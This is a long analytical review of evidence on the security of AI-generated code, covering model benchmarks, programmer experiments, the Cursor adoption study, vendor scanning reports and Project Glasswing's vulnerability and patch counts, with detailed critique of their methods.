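Veracode reports no results for human programmers on the same tasks, so the 38% failure rate doesn't show whether the October models write more or less secure code than professionals would. The rate isn't a measure of vulnerability density either, because Veracode picks tasks where a flaw is possible, and most ordinary code offers no opportunity for flaws such as SQL injection.

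Few studies compare AI-written code with a fair human baseline. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) reviews several direct comparisons and finds that they contradict one another. One analysed more than 500,000 code samples, but gave the models a description and a function header taken from the finished human code, so the models' task differed from the humans'. Another gave people and models the same 72 tasks, but one person wrote all the human answers.

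Absolute failure rates also depend heavily on the detector. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) checked 3,500 programs from seven models with a tool that searches for inputs that make a calculation go wrong, and judged 55.8% of them vulnerable. On a set of 250 programs, the tool flagged 162 (64.8%), while two common scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, together flagged 19 (7.6%).

Blain and Noiseux conclude that the other scanners miss real flaws, but they founded the company behind the new tool, and they define a flaw broadly. They count a program that reserves memory for *n* numbers as vulnerable if a huge *n* would make the calculation overflow. The overflow matters if an attacker can choose *n*, but a mathematical proof that it can happen doesn't show that an attacker can trigger it. If *n* is always 12, for example, the code is harmless.

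### Instructions, feedback and agents

In a test by Blain and Noiseux, explicitly asking for secure code cut the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%, a difference of ten programs out of 250 that could easily be chance. The instructions made almost no difference to memory allocation and helped modestly with passwords and cryptography. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), an experiment on 400 complete web applications built by two agentic tools, treats it as unsurprising that such instructions reduce the number of scanner findings. The measured effect may depend as much on which flaws a detector looks for as on the wording of the prompt.

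Specific feedback seems to work better. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) tested four Claude models on 26 Python tasks and scanned the resulting programs. Between 31% and 54% of first drafts had no findings. That rose to between 65% and 75% after the models revised their code using the scanners' findings, another model's review and guidance on each weakness. But the same tools supplied the feedback and scanned the repaired code, so part of the improvement may come from changes that merely satisfied those tools. The repairs also introduced at least one new type of finding in 15% to 22% of cases.

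Testing agents inside existing projects comes even closer to how programmers use AI in 2026. SecRepoBench, a benchmark published that year, tests whether agents complete code securely in real repositories. Working in a repository adds risks that isolated tasks leave out. For example, an agent can copy a flawed pattern from the surrounding files, the kind of problem named in the title of *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026). Such a benchmark still doesn't include code review, where a colleague might reject the change.

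### Experiments with programmers

Controlled experiments can show whether people write less secure code when they have an AI assistant. The two best-known ones used Codex, an early OpenAI coding model (not the company's later agent of the same name). Perry and colleagues found that people with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to overestimate its security, but Sandoval and colleagues found that students with the assistant introduced serious security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than students without it. A third experiment, by Asare and colleagues, found that GitHub Copilot improved security on a harder problem and made no difference on an easier one.

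*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) and *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) used newer models in their experiments.

| Experiment | Participants | Tool | Task | Security with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students | Codex | Shopping list in C | Little difference |
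| Perry and colleagues | 47 students and professionals | Codex | Five security tasks in three languages | Worse |
| Asare and colleagues | 25 students and professionals | Copilot | Sign-in and transactions in C | Better on the harder problem |
| Jost and colleagues | 159 developers | Gemini, free or paid | Web application with user accounts | No significant difference |
| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | Copilot with GPT-4o | Secure connection and Google login in Java | No significant difference |

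Perry's and Sandoval's experiments differed in too many ways to tell which one explains their different results. The teams used different versions of Codex, and Sandoval's recruited only students. The tasks are another plausible explanation. Perry's participants worked on problems where the main difficulty was security, so a bad suggestion could directly produce a vulnerability. Sandoval's students built an ordinary data structure, and their security bugs were by-products of ordinary programming mistakes. An assistant that helps people avoid ordinary mistakes but gives poor advice on cryptography could produce both results.

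Mousavi and colleagues had each participant do one task with Copilot and the other without it, and block-randomised the order and which task came with Copilot. For the Google login task, 20 of 22 people with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it. The Copilot group also finished sooner, in 23 minutes on average instead of 62. But none of the programs in the experiment was fully secure, with or without Copilot. For example, none checked that it had connected to the right server.

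Every working login was insecure, with or without Copilot. When everyone makes the same mistake, an experiment can't show whether AI makes that mistake more or less common, so "no significant difference" is weak evidence that Copilot is harmless. The difference in how many people got a login working may matter more, because a programmer who gives up releases no vulnerability. Twice as many people produced a working but insecure login with Copilot as without it.

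Only two of the 44 participants deliberately brought up security with Copilot, although the researchers had told all of them that security would count. The researchers later added a request for a security review to 38 saved chats. Copilot then corrected 13 of 14 outdated or unspecified encryption settings, but added only 42% of the missing server checks. In the login task, it didn't mention several missing protections.

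Jost and colleagues assigned developers hired through the freelancing site Upwork to use no AI, free Gemini or paid Gemini. Reviewers gave each working program one point for each of five vulnerabilities it avoided. The average scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for comparing three groups.

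These data weakly suggest that Gemini helped. The odds of avoiding a given vulnerability were 31% higher with free Gemini than with no AI (95% range: 12% lower to 93% higher), so a large harmful effect on this task is unlikely. The benefit was concentrated in familiar problems. About 40% of developers without AI stored passwords insecurely, versus 19% of those with Gemini. Nearly everyone in all three groups left the application open to cross-site request forgery, in which another website tricks a user's browser into sending a command.

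The comparison is weaker because the researchers excluded 30 of the 189 participants for using the wrong tools and another 21 whose programs didn't work. If weaker programmers were more likely to be excluded from one group than another, the remaining groups would differ even if Gemini had no effect.

Neither 2026 experiment tested a coding agent that edits a whole project. Both also lasted only hours, so they can't show whether people get better at checking AI code with practice or stop checking it.

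### Projects that adopted Cursor

He, Miller and colleagues studied real projects over 20 months in *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025). They searched GitHub for configuration files of Cursor, the AI editor, and found 806 projects with at least ten stars that had adopted it between January 2024 and March 2025. They dated each project's adoption from its first commit of such a file.

They then looked for similar projects without the file. They used a statistical model to estimate how likely each project was to adopt Cursor, based on its age and recent activity, such as its numbers of users, releases and pull requests. They matched each adopter with up to three projects that had similar estimates and the same main programming language, which gave 1,380 comparison projects.

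The researchers then used a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change in one group with the change in the other. If warnings rose by 50% among adopters and by 15% among comparison projects, the estimated effect of adoption would be an increase of about 30%, since 1.50 ÷ 1.15 is about 1.30. Until they adopted Cursor, later adopters also served as comparisons for earlier ones. The researchers repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, including one by the economists Callaway and Sant'Anna.

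| Outcome | Main method | Callaway and Sant'Anna's method |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | +53.6% |
| Commits per month | +2.6% (not significant) | −0.7% (not significant) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% | −10.5% (not significant) |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | −3.8% (not significant) |

In the main analysis, the number of lines added rose three- to fivefold in the first month but was back to normal after two months. There were lasting increases in warnings from static analysis, which scans code without running it, and in complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to understand.

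The causal claim assumes parallel trends, meaning that without Cursor, the adopters would on average have followed the same trend as the comparison projects. Nobody can observe that trend, so He and colleagues compared the two groups from six to two months before adoption and found no significant difference in their trends.

This check can't rule out a sudden change of plan. A team might get new funding, decide to rebuild its product and install Cursor in the same week. Its output would have jumped even without Cursor, and nothing in the previous six months would have predicted the jump. The observed pattern, a huge jump in the first month followed by a return to normal, could come from such a burst of planned work or, as the researchers suggest, from teams trying Cursor with enthusiasm and then losing interest.

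Matching only partly solves this problem. The matching model could correctly identify the adopter in a random pair of one adopter and one non-adopter 83% to 91% of the time. The researchers regard this as good performance, but it also shows how different adopters were from other projects to begin with. The model could match only on what GitHub records, which doesn't include a team's plans or skill.

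Further checks support some causal effect. Warnings and complexity rose more in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files made at least 80% of the commits, and the results held when the researchers kept only active projects. However, nearly half of the adopters also showed signs of using other AI tools, and comparison projects may have used Copilot or ChatGPT without leaving a trace, so the study doesn't compare coding with AI to coding without it.

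The disagreement between methods is a bigger worry. The main estimate for warnings has a 95% range of about +18% to +44%, while the Callaway and Sant'Anna estimate ranges from about −30% to +14%, so the two don't overlap even though they use the same projects. He and colleagues point out that the second method is noisier when few projects adopt in the same month, but noise alone seems unlikely to explain a gap this large. The methods also adjust differently for changes during the study. The main one accounts for a project's current number of lines, which Cursor itself can change. The estimated 30% rise is therefore hard to interpret and isn't settled.

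A separate model adjusts for program size, which gives some information about the density of warnings. After this adjustment, Cursor's remaining effect on warnings is about −1%, with a 95% range of −7% to +6%. If this model is right, programs with Cursor gain warnings mainly because they gain code. Complexity still rises by about 9% after the adjustment.

Most of these warnings are unrelated to security. In a sample of the adopters' warnings, violations of naming conventions increased the most. New security warnings rose from 1.8 to 3.8 per project per month, but made up less than 2% of all new warnings in both periods. The researchers had no comparison group for that increase and present it only as a description. The adopters were typically small projects, with a median of three contributors and 51 stars, so the results may not apply to a company with a security team.

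Other project studies come no closer to establishing a causal effect on vulnerabilities. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) compares projects before and after their first recorded AI chat, but describes its results as associations because a project may change in other ways at the same time. The undiscussed pull requests in *The Quiet Contributions* introduced 48 kinds of weakness and fixed 49. Those counts don't show whether the pull requests introduced more weaknesses than they fixed, and there is no comparison with what people would have done instead.

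### How much more code?

Veracode's failure rate fell from 44% to 38% in October 2026. If the vulnerability density of released AI code fell by the same proportion, a 16% increase in the amount of that code would bring the inflow of vulnerabilities back to its old level.

AI can write a large share of code without increasing the total amount. Veracode claims that AI writes about half of all committed code in organisations that have adopted it. If that half only replaces code that people would have written themselves, the total hasn't changed.

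Estimates of how much AI increases output vary with what researchers measure. In company field experiments cited by He and colleagues, AI raised productivity by 22% to 36%, mostly with older tools that complete a programmer's code. An analysis of Copilot data found only 6.5% more accepted pull requests per project. Another study estimated that Python packages had 17.8% more releases after Copilot became available, compared with similar packages in R. Egli and Balebako cite a randomised trial by Becker and colleagues in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI.

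The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. Suppose AI tools raise coding activity by 180% but releases by only 30%, because much of the extra code never ships. Suppose also that vulnerability density falls by 30%.

| Measure of volume | Growth | Inflow compared with before | Fall in density needed to cancel the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding activity | +180% | 2.8 × 0.7 = 1.96 | 64% |
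| Releases | +30% | 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91 | 23% |

By the first measure, the inflow almost doubles. By the second, it falls by 9%.

Releases are closer to the right measure of the inflow, because a flaw in an abandoned experiment never reaches a user. But a release can contain ten changed lines or ten thousand, and if AI makes each release twice as large, counting releases misses half the code. The best measure would be the number of new or changed lines that ship, multiplied by the vulnerabilities per new or changed line. Mixing units, such as by multiplying vulnerabilities per line by growth in commits, gives a number with no clear meaning.

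The number of installations is the relevant measure for exposure, but coding activity is better for other purposes. A security team that reviews every proposed change has to read the rejected ones too, so its workload depends on activity. Activity may also be the only measure available for the many in-house programs that have no formal releases.

In real projects, adopting Cursor raised lines added by 28.6% but commits by only 2.6%. If vulnerability density stays about the same, as the size-adjusted model suggests, these two measures would imply very different increases in the inflow of new vulnerabilities. Even the line count is imperfect, because it includes lines that a later commit replaces before the next release.

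### Unpublished results and old models

Studies with striking results are easier to publish and publicise than studies that find nothing. This matters most when studies are small. If AI has a modest effect, an experiment with 25 or 50 people will usually miss it, and the few that reach statistical significance will tend to be those where chance exaggerated the effect. If those few are more likely to be published, the published average will be too large. Several null results were published, including those of Sandoval, Mousavi and Jost, so this bias hasn't hidden all of them. But readers can't see the experiments that researchers abandoned, and the published ones are too few and too different for the usual statistical tests of publication bias.

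Commercial interests can have a similar effect. Companies that sell scanners benefit when AI code looks dangerous, and companies that sell coding models benefit when it looks safe. These incentives may influence which tests they run and announce, though they don't make the companies' numbers false. Researchers could reduce both problems by registering their outcome measures and analysis plans before they collect data.

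Summaries of the same experiment can also conflict, so a reader's idea of the evidence can depend on which summary they read. Blain and Noiseux cite Sandoval's experiment as showing that people who accepted AI suggestions without review introduced more vulnerabilities than people who wrote code from scratch. Jost and colleagues cite it as a sign that AI didn't introduce new security risks.

The tools change faster than researchers can study them. The Cursor data end in August 2025, and Mousavi's experiment, published in July 2026, used GPT-4o. Neither includes models like those at the top of Veracode's October 2026 ranking.

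Old results are not necessarily too pessimistic about coding with AI today. Veracode's average barely moved for a year while models improved in other ways. In Surikov's test, the newer Claude Sonnet 5 produced clean first drafts 35% of the time, compared with 47% for Sonnet 4.6. Programmers' habits change too. Someone who accepted one suggested line at a time in 2022 may now accept a whole application without reading it, so even a safer model could lead to a less secure product.

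Repeating a fixed test on each new model helps, but published tests become less reliable over time. The prompts in Surikov's study come from a public collection that also includes secure solutions. A model trained on those solutions can score higher without writing safer code elsewhere. A test would need some private tasks that are equally difficult in each edition.

### The missing trial

Giving teams access to an AI tool in random order would provide a better answer. Suppose several companies enrol 60 software teams and use a lottery to divide them into four groups. The first group gets a coding agent in January, the second in April, the third in July and the last in October. Teams keep their existing tools until their turn.

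Every month until October, the researchers can compare teams that have the agent with teams still waiting for it. The lottery solves the main problem with the Cursor study, because a team can't choose to start using the agent when it begins a large project. Every team gets the agent within the year, which should make companies more willing to take part. The researchers should analyse each team by its assigned date, even if it ignores the agent or starts early, because dropping those teams would undo the benefit of the lottery.

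The main outcome should be the number of confirmed vulnerabilities each team adds to released software per month, which depends on both the quality and the volume of its code. The researchers should also report vulnerabilities per thousand new or changed lines, to show whether quality or volume changed. They would also need to count the old vulnerabilities each team removes, because an agent may add some flaws while fixing others.

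Security auditors would examine samples of the released code without knowing which teams had the agent. The researchers would first remove signatures and comments that mention AI. Auditors might still recognise AI code by its style, so they should record which teams they think had the agent, to show how well the blinding worked. The researchers could also plant known flaws in copies of the code to estimate how many the auditors miss in each group's code.

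The audit would be expensive. If teams without the agent produce one vulnerability in every ten thousand lines, the illustrative density from earlier, and the agent raises that by 30%, auditors would have to examine about four million lines, split evenly between teams with and without the agent, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would have to find about 460 vulnerabilities. This assumes that they miss nothing and that the teams are otherwise alike, so a real trial would need more code. AI tools could do some of the searching, but a model may overlook the same mistakes it makes when writing code, so people would have to check a random sample of the code the tools had passed as clean.

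A trial comparing coding with AI to coding without it may no longer be practical. In the experiment by Jost and colleagues, seven people in the group without AI used it anyway, and a pilot participant withdrew after learning that AI was not allowed. A trial with current teams would mostly measure the effect of adding a new agent to older AI tools. Companies deciding whether to buy the agent need that comparison, but it would not measure the total effect of AI coding.

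## What can security companies' data show?

Companies that sell security tools already collect some of the data such a trial would need. Customers let them scan private code, such as a bank's payment tool, that never appears in the CVE catalogue. They scan the same application repeatedly, so they can tell whether a flaw is new or was there last year. For each finding, they can store an opening date, when a scan first reported it. They can also store a closing date, when a scan no longer found it, which CVE entries don't include.

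Outsiders see only the totals that the companies choose to publish, usually in reports that also advertise their products. Apiiro's *4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities* (2025) compares developers who use AI assistants with colleagues who don't. Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) covers applications that customers submit for scanning, and is separate from the company's tests of AI models. Black Duck's *2026 OSSRA Report* (2026) counts known flaws in the open-source components of commercial programs. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts "secrets", the passwords and access keys that programmers leave in their code.

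| | Whose code | What it counts | Comparison | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apiiro | Tens of thousands of repositories at Fortune 50 companies | Security findings | Developers with and without AI assistants | 3–4 times the commits, 10 times the findings |
| Veracode | 1.6 million applications | 141.3 million raw findings | 2025 and 2026 reports | Organisations with a known flaw over a year old rose from 74% to 82% |
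| Black Duck | 947 commercial codebases | Known flaws in components, including every copy | Scans from 2023–24 and 2024–25 | Average per codebase rose from 280 to 581 |
| GitGuardian | Public code on GitHub | Leaked secrets | 2024 and 2025 | 28.65 million new secrets, up 34% |

### More code or worse code?

GitGuardian's total is the easiest to interpret because the company also reports how much code it scanned. New leaked secrets rose by 34% in 2025 because people published more code. Public commits rose by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%.

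GitGuardian also reports that 3.2% of commits signed by Claude Code leaked a secret in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. Claude Code's monthly rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, 2.4 times the human rate, but by December it had fallen to 13, about the same as humans'. For much of the year, its commits had about twice as many lines as human ones, which may explain most of the gap.

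The yearly and monthly figures are inconsistent. The yearly average of 3.2% is higher than the highest monthly rate of 3.1%, even though roughly a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits came in December, when the rate was 1.3%. GitGuardian doesn't explain this, so the claim that Claude Code leaks twice as many secrets should be treated with caution.

Three increases, multiplied together, account for all of Black Duck's doubling. Compared with a year earlier, the average program had 30% more open-source components, 19% more distinct flaws per component, and 35% more copies of each flaw.

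The extra copies increase exposure but don't add distinct flaws. Four old flaws in jQuery, a library for building web pages, each affect at least a quarter of the codebases, although patches have existed for years. If a developer adds an old version of jQuery to a tenth place in the same program, Black Duck counts its flaws a tenth time.

The medians rose much less than the averages. The median number of flaws per codebase rose by 32%, from 59 to 78, while the median number of files rose by 35%. By this rough measure, the number of known flaws per file stayed about the same.

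Apiiro gives too little information for a similar calculation. The AI users had ten times the findings and three to four times the commits, or about three times as many findings per commit. But they also opened fewer and much larger pull requests, and Apiiro doesn't say how many lines of code anyone wrote.

The company reports a second tenfold figure, which is easy to confuse with the first. In June 2025, AI-generated code added more than 10,000 findings a month, ten times as many as in December 2024. If AI also wrote ten times as much code in June, the number of findings per line didn't change. Growth on that scale is possible, since GitGuardian counted 22 Claude Code commits in January 2025 and 2.16 million in December.

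None of Apiiro's figures for particular kinds of flaw shows a tenfold rise. Ways for a user to gain extra privileges rose by 322%, or about fourfold, and design flaws rose by 153%. Logic bugs fell by more than 60%. Apiiro doesn't say whether these are changes in the number of flaws or in the number per unit of code. If they are changes in the number of flaws, something else, perhaps vulnerable components, must have risen more than tenfold. If they are changes per unit of code, much of the overall tenfold rise comes from there being more code.

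### When the scanner changes

A component scanner compares the parts of a program with a list of known flaws. When the list grows, the scanner reports more flaws in a program that hasn't changed.

For example, Black Duck says the number of CVE entries for the Linux kernel rose from 290 in 2023 to over 3,500 in 2024, which added hundreds of flaws to the count for any codebase containing the kernel. If one codebase in ten contained it and each gained 800 flaws, the average would rise by 80, nearly the whole increase in distinct flaws per codebase, from 154 to 237. This is only an illustration, because Black Duck doesn't publish how many codebases contained the kernel. But a few codebases with huge increases would also explain why the average rose so much more than the median. The scans ended in October 2025, so the 2026 surge in CVE entries will probably push up the next edition's figures in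 the same way.

GitGuardian deals with changes in its tools better than the other three companies do. It reprocessed its data back to 2021 with its updated system, so that a better filter for false alarms wouldn't distort the trend. But it also added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services, and it doesn't say clearly whether all of them ran on the old code too.

Veracode doesn't report how its scanning rules changed. Its headline figure measures "security debt", meaning known flaws that have stayed open for more than a year, so new rules could affect it only after a delay. If Veracode added a rule in 2024 that found old mistakes in thousands of applications, those left open would have become debt in 2025.

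### Who the customers are

Companies that pay for security scans differ from companies that don't. They may care more about security, or they may have bought the scanner after an attack. If that difference stayed the same every year, it wouldn't affect the trend much, but a change in the mix of customers would.

Black Duck examines different codebases each year. Many belong to companies that someone wants to buy, so the sample depends on which industries have mergers. Energy companies' share doubled in the latest edition and healthcare's fell sharply. Black Duck splits large codebases into "projects" for analysis, and the largest number of projects in one codebase rose from 21 to 50. The codebase with the most flaws had 38,998, which added 41 to the average of 581 per codebase.

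Veracode counts an organisation as having security debt if it has any flaw over a year old. A customer that has 40 applications scanned instead of 20 is therefore more likely to count, even if none of the applications got worse. Scanning more applications can't explain the whole increase, because the share of individual applications with debt also rose, from 42% to 49%. But that share could rise if Veracode had been scanning the average application for longer, since its flaws would have had more time to turn a year old. Veracode leaves out applications active for less than a year, but doesn't publish the average age of the rest.

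Apiiro's comparison has a different selection problem. Apiiro compares developers within large companies but doesn't say whether it matched them by job or project. As in the Cursor study, teams may start using AI just when they begin a large project.

### What counts as a finding, and what makes the headline

Apiiro's data are findings, including vulnerable components, exposed passwords and misconfigured cloud services, although its title refers to "10x Vulnerabilities". Apiiro doesn't say how many of these findings anyone confirmed. Veracode calls its own 141.3 million findings "raw".

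Counting only the secrets confirmed to work can make the danger look much smaller. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to other tools, and confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked. Some of the others may also work, because GitGuardian can't test many kinds of secret.

All four companies sell products that address the problems they report. Apiiro ends its post by recommending that anyone who adopts an AI coding assistant also adopt Apiiro's AI security agent. The companies' interests show mainly in the figures they emphasise. For example, Black Duck leads with the average, which doubled, although the median rose by only a third.

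Veracode reports that high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning those that are both severe and likely to be exploited, rose from 8.3% to 11.3% of all flaws. It calls this a 36% "surge", but the share would have risen by the same amount if the number of high-risk flaws had stayed constant and the total number of flaws had fallen by 27%. Veracode doesn't publish either number, so we can't tell whether the number of high-risk flaws rose.

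Some of the companies' figures have improved, though these get less attention. The share of applications with a high-severity flaw fell from 56% to 51% in Veracode's data, and the share of codebases with a high-risk flaw fell from 81% to 78% in Black Duck's. These measures count a program with one serious flaw the same as a program with a hundred, but the declines don't fit the claim that AI is making all software less secure.

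### Findings opened against findings closed

*Prioritization to Prediction*, a series of reports by the Cyentia Institute, a research company, provides the most direct published evidence on whether organisations' backlogs of unfixed flaws are shrinking or growing. It compares the number of new flaws found in their systems each month with the number they close. Kenna Security, which sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first, paid for the research and supplied the data.

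Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 3* (2019) used records of more than two billion vulnerabilities from nearly 300 Kenna customers. A total that large must count a flaw once for every machine that has it, so it measures exposure within these organisations. For each organisation, Cyentia compared the number of high-risk flaws opened per month with the number closed. A flaw was high-risk if someone had published code for exploiting it or attackers were already using it.

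About half of the organisations were falling behind, one in six was keeping up, and a third were gaining ground.

*A Look at What Makes a Vulnerability Survive in the Remediation Race*, by Kenna's competitor Tenable, found that only 5.5% of organisations fix more flaws than they discover in a given period, a much gloomier figure than Cyentia's. Tenable's figure seems to cover all flaws, while Cyentia's covers only the most dangerous ones, which Kenna's software marked for its customers to fix first. Both figures could be right, because an organisation can reduce its dangerous flaws while its total backlog grows.

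Cyentia also found that a typical organisation, large or small, closes about one in ten of its open flaws each month. In its *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 8*, which used data from 500 firms, the median was about 15%. According to Empirical Security's *Capacity is King*, low-capacity organisations in that volume closed 6.6% a month and high-capacity ones closed 27.1%.

The share of its flaws that an organisation closes each month can't show whether it is falling behind unless we also know the number of new flaws. Cyentia Institute's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), a summary of the Veracode report, describes a median of about 10% a month as too slow to keep pace with new flaws. But a backlog, like the stock in the earlier example, settles at the number of new flaws a month divided by the closing rate. With 100 new flaws a month and a closing rate of 10%, the backlog settles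 at 1,000 flaws.

The rise from 10% to 15% across Cyentia's volumes may not be real, because the firms in the sample changed between volumes. If it is, organisations could handle 50% more new flaws without a larger backlog.

No report from 2025 or 2026 seems to publish the same comparison of flaws opened and closed. Veracode has the dates needed to make one, and its security evangelist, Chris Wysopal, says in a press release that "the pace of flaw creation is outstripping the current capacity for remediation" (Veracode, 2026). But the company doesn't publish how many flaws its customers opened and closed.

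The figures Veracode does publish are mixed. Half of all flaws were closed within 243 days, down from 252 the year before, and the share of applications with any flaw fell from 80% to 78%. More applications have year-old flaws, which suggests that backlogs are growing. But a backlog can grow even as fewer new flaws arrive. If a company closes 100 flaws a month and the number opened falls from 120 to 110, its backlog still grows by ten a month. Growing backlogs are therefore weak evidence that AI coding has increased the number of new flaws, and Veracode says it didn't explicitly measure AI use.

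Closing dates can also be wrong. Veracode noticed that thousands of findings had closed in a single scan of some applications. Developers had scanned the wrong files, which opened the findings, and then scanned the right ones, which made the findings disappear. The most extreme 0.01% of these events accounted for more than a tenth of all closed findings. Veracode removed mass closures before its analysis. Otherwise, developers would have seemed to fix flaws much faster than they did.

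GitGuardian tracks closures more reliably by retesting the same leaked secrets each January. Of those that worked in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026. Deleting a password from the code doesn't help if the password still works, and retesting would detect such cases.

### Finding a flaw doesn't add one

An opening date says nothing about when a programmer added the flaw, and the net measure leaves out latent flaws. Suppose two companies each start the year with 2,000 latent flaws and a backlog of 200 known ones:

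| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws added to the code | 100 | 900 |
| Flaws found (opened) | 600 | 400 |
| Flaws fixed (closed) | 500 | 500 |
| Known backlog | 200 → 300 | 200 → 100 |
| Latent flaws | 2,000 → 1,500 | 2,000 → 2,500 |
| Total stock | 2,200 → 1,800 | 2,200 → 2,600 |

Cyentia would put Company A in its "falling behind" group and Company B in its "gaining ground" group, even though A's software has become safer and B's less safe. A company that starts using a good AI tool to search its old code will look like A for a while. A company that ships AI-written code with flaws its scanner can't detect will look like B.

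Cyentia's measure also covers only flaws with a CVE entry, so it leaves out most of the software a company writes for itself. The number of opened flaws rises as more CVEs are published, but by less than one might expect, because only about a third of published CVEs ever appeared in these organisations' systems.

### What a company would have to publish

A scanning company could provide much better evidence with data it already has or could easily collect. It would need to publish:

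- Results for a fixed panel of applications, with the number that dropped out each year. Otherwise, a change in customers can look like a change in security.
- Results from a frozen set of rules, which the company runs on every year's code alongside its current rules. For components, it should also freeze the list of known flaws, so that a campaign to number old bugs doesn't affect the trend.
- The number of lines scanned, with new and changed lines listed separately. This would show whether extra flaws come from more code or worse code.
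- The share of findings that experts confirm in a random sample, for AI-written and other code. If findings rise from 1,000 to 1,500 while the confirmed share falls from 40% to 25%, the number of real flaws falls from 400 to 375.
- A record of which teams used which AI tools in each month, preferably from the tools' usage logs instead of signatures in the code. Researchers could then make the same kind of comparison as in the Cursor study.
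- The number of findings opened and closed each month, and why each one closed. Fixing a flaw, deleting the code and deciding to ignore the warning all shorten the list, but ignoring a warning leaves the flaw in place.

The four reports meet few of these conditions:

| | Apiiro | Veracode | Black Duck | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed panel | Not stated | Not stated | No | No, but covers public GitHub |
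| Frozen rules | Not stated | Not stated | No | Partly, by reprocessing old data |
| Amount of code | Ratio of commits only | No | Files and components | Commits |
| Confirmed-flaw rate | No | No | No | Internal estimate of about 99% precision |
| AI use | Yes, method not stated | No | No | Yes, from signatures |
| Opened and closed | Opened only | Closing speed only | No | New secrets, and a retest of old ones |

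Veracode may be in the best position to fill the gaps, because it scans private code repeatedly and already calculates how long flaws stay open. It could publish the missing totals without identifying any customers. Kenna removed identifying details from its records before Cyentia analysed them, and Cyentia could still calculate which organisations were fixing vulnerabilities faster than new ones appeared.

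## How many known vulnerabilities are removed from running systems?

Counts of opened and closed findings show how fast companies remove known vulnerabilities from the systems they run. Much of the software on those systems comes from someone else, so a known flaw in it remains until the maintainers accept a report, fix the code and release the fix, and the company installs it. Anthropic publishes figures for several of these steps from its Project Glasswing. These figures help show where flaws accumulate.

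### Project Glasswing's totals

Anthropic started the project in April 2026 so that selected companies could search their own software with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic itself also searched open-source projects with Claude, and the two efforts have separate totals.

Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* cites more than 129,000 verified flaws that the partners found between April and July as grounds for guarded optimism. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic's own scans found another 5,500 between April and October, and that more than 33,000 flaws in all were rated high or critical.

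The partners' total comes from a survey. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that only 33 organisations supplied data and that over 9,300 patches have been released so far, which would be 7% of the flaws. That is a minimum, because fewer than half of the partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. If the partners that disclosed this had found a third of the flaws, their own patching rate would be about 21%.

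Outsiders can't check any of this, because the partners' findings are mostly private. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws in an earlier status report had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. His complaint applies less to the open-source scans, for which Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard with the number of flaws at each stage and a ledger of every finding it has reported or plans to report. The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026).

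| Stage (open-source scans only) | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Advisories | 88 | 733 |

Many flaws skip a stage, so a row isn't always a subset of the one above it. Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports went through outside review. Anthropic sent the other 3,225, which may include false alarms, straight to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unchecked findings. The firms judged more than 4,100 other findings to be real, but these hadn't led to reports through outside review. Some were duplicates or already known. Others were waiting because Anthropic and the firms didn't have enough people to report them.

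The November figure in the last row adds up 230 CVE entries and 503 GitHub advisories. It isn't a count of published or repaired flaws either, because one flaw can have both, some of the entries aren't public yet, and a flaw can get an entry before it gets a patch, so there can be more advisories than patches.

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, partly because Anthropic stopped counting duplicate reports. In early October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the November figure is lower because many of its reports described the same bugs as its other reports. With the October figure, the patched share would be about 9%.

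Meanwhile, the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,458. Maintainers patched about 100 a month between May and November. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the list, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The wait should be shorter, since some of the reports will turn out to be wrong. But so far, Glasswing's open-source scans have mainly found flaws that have not yet been fixed.

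### 217 fixes or 629?

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count of 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September, and calls the result "a staggering failure".

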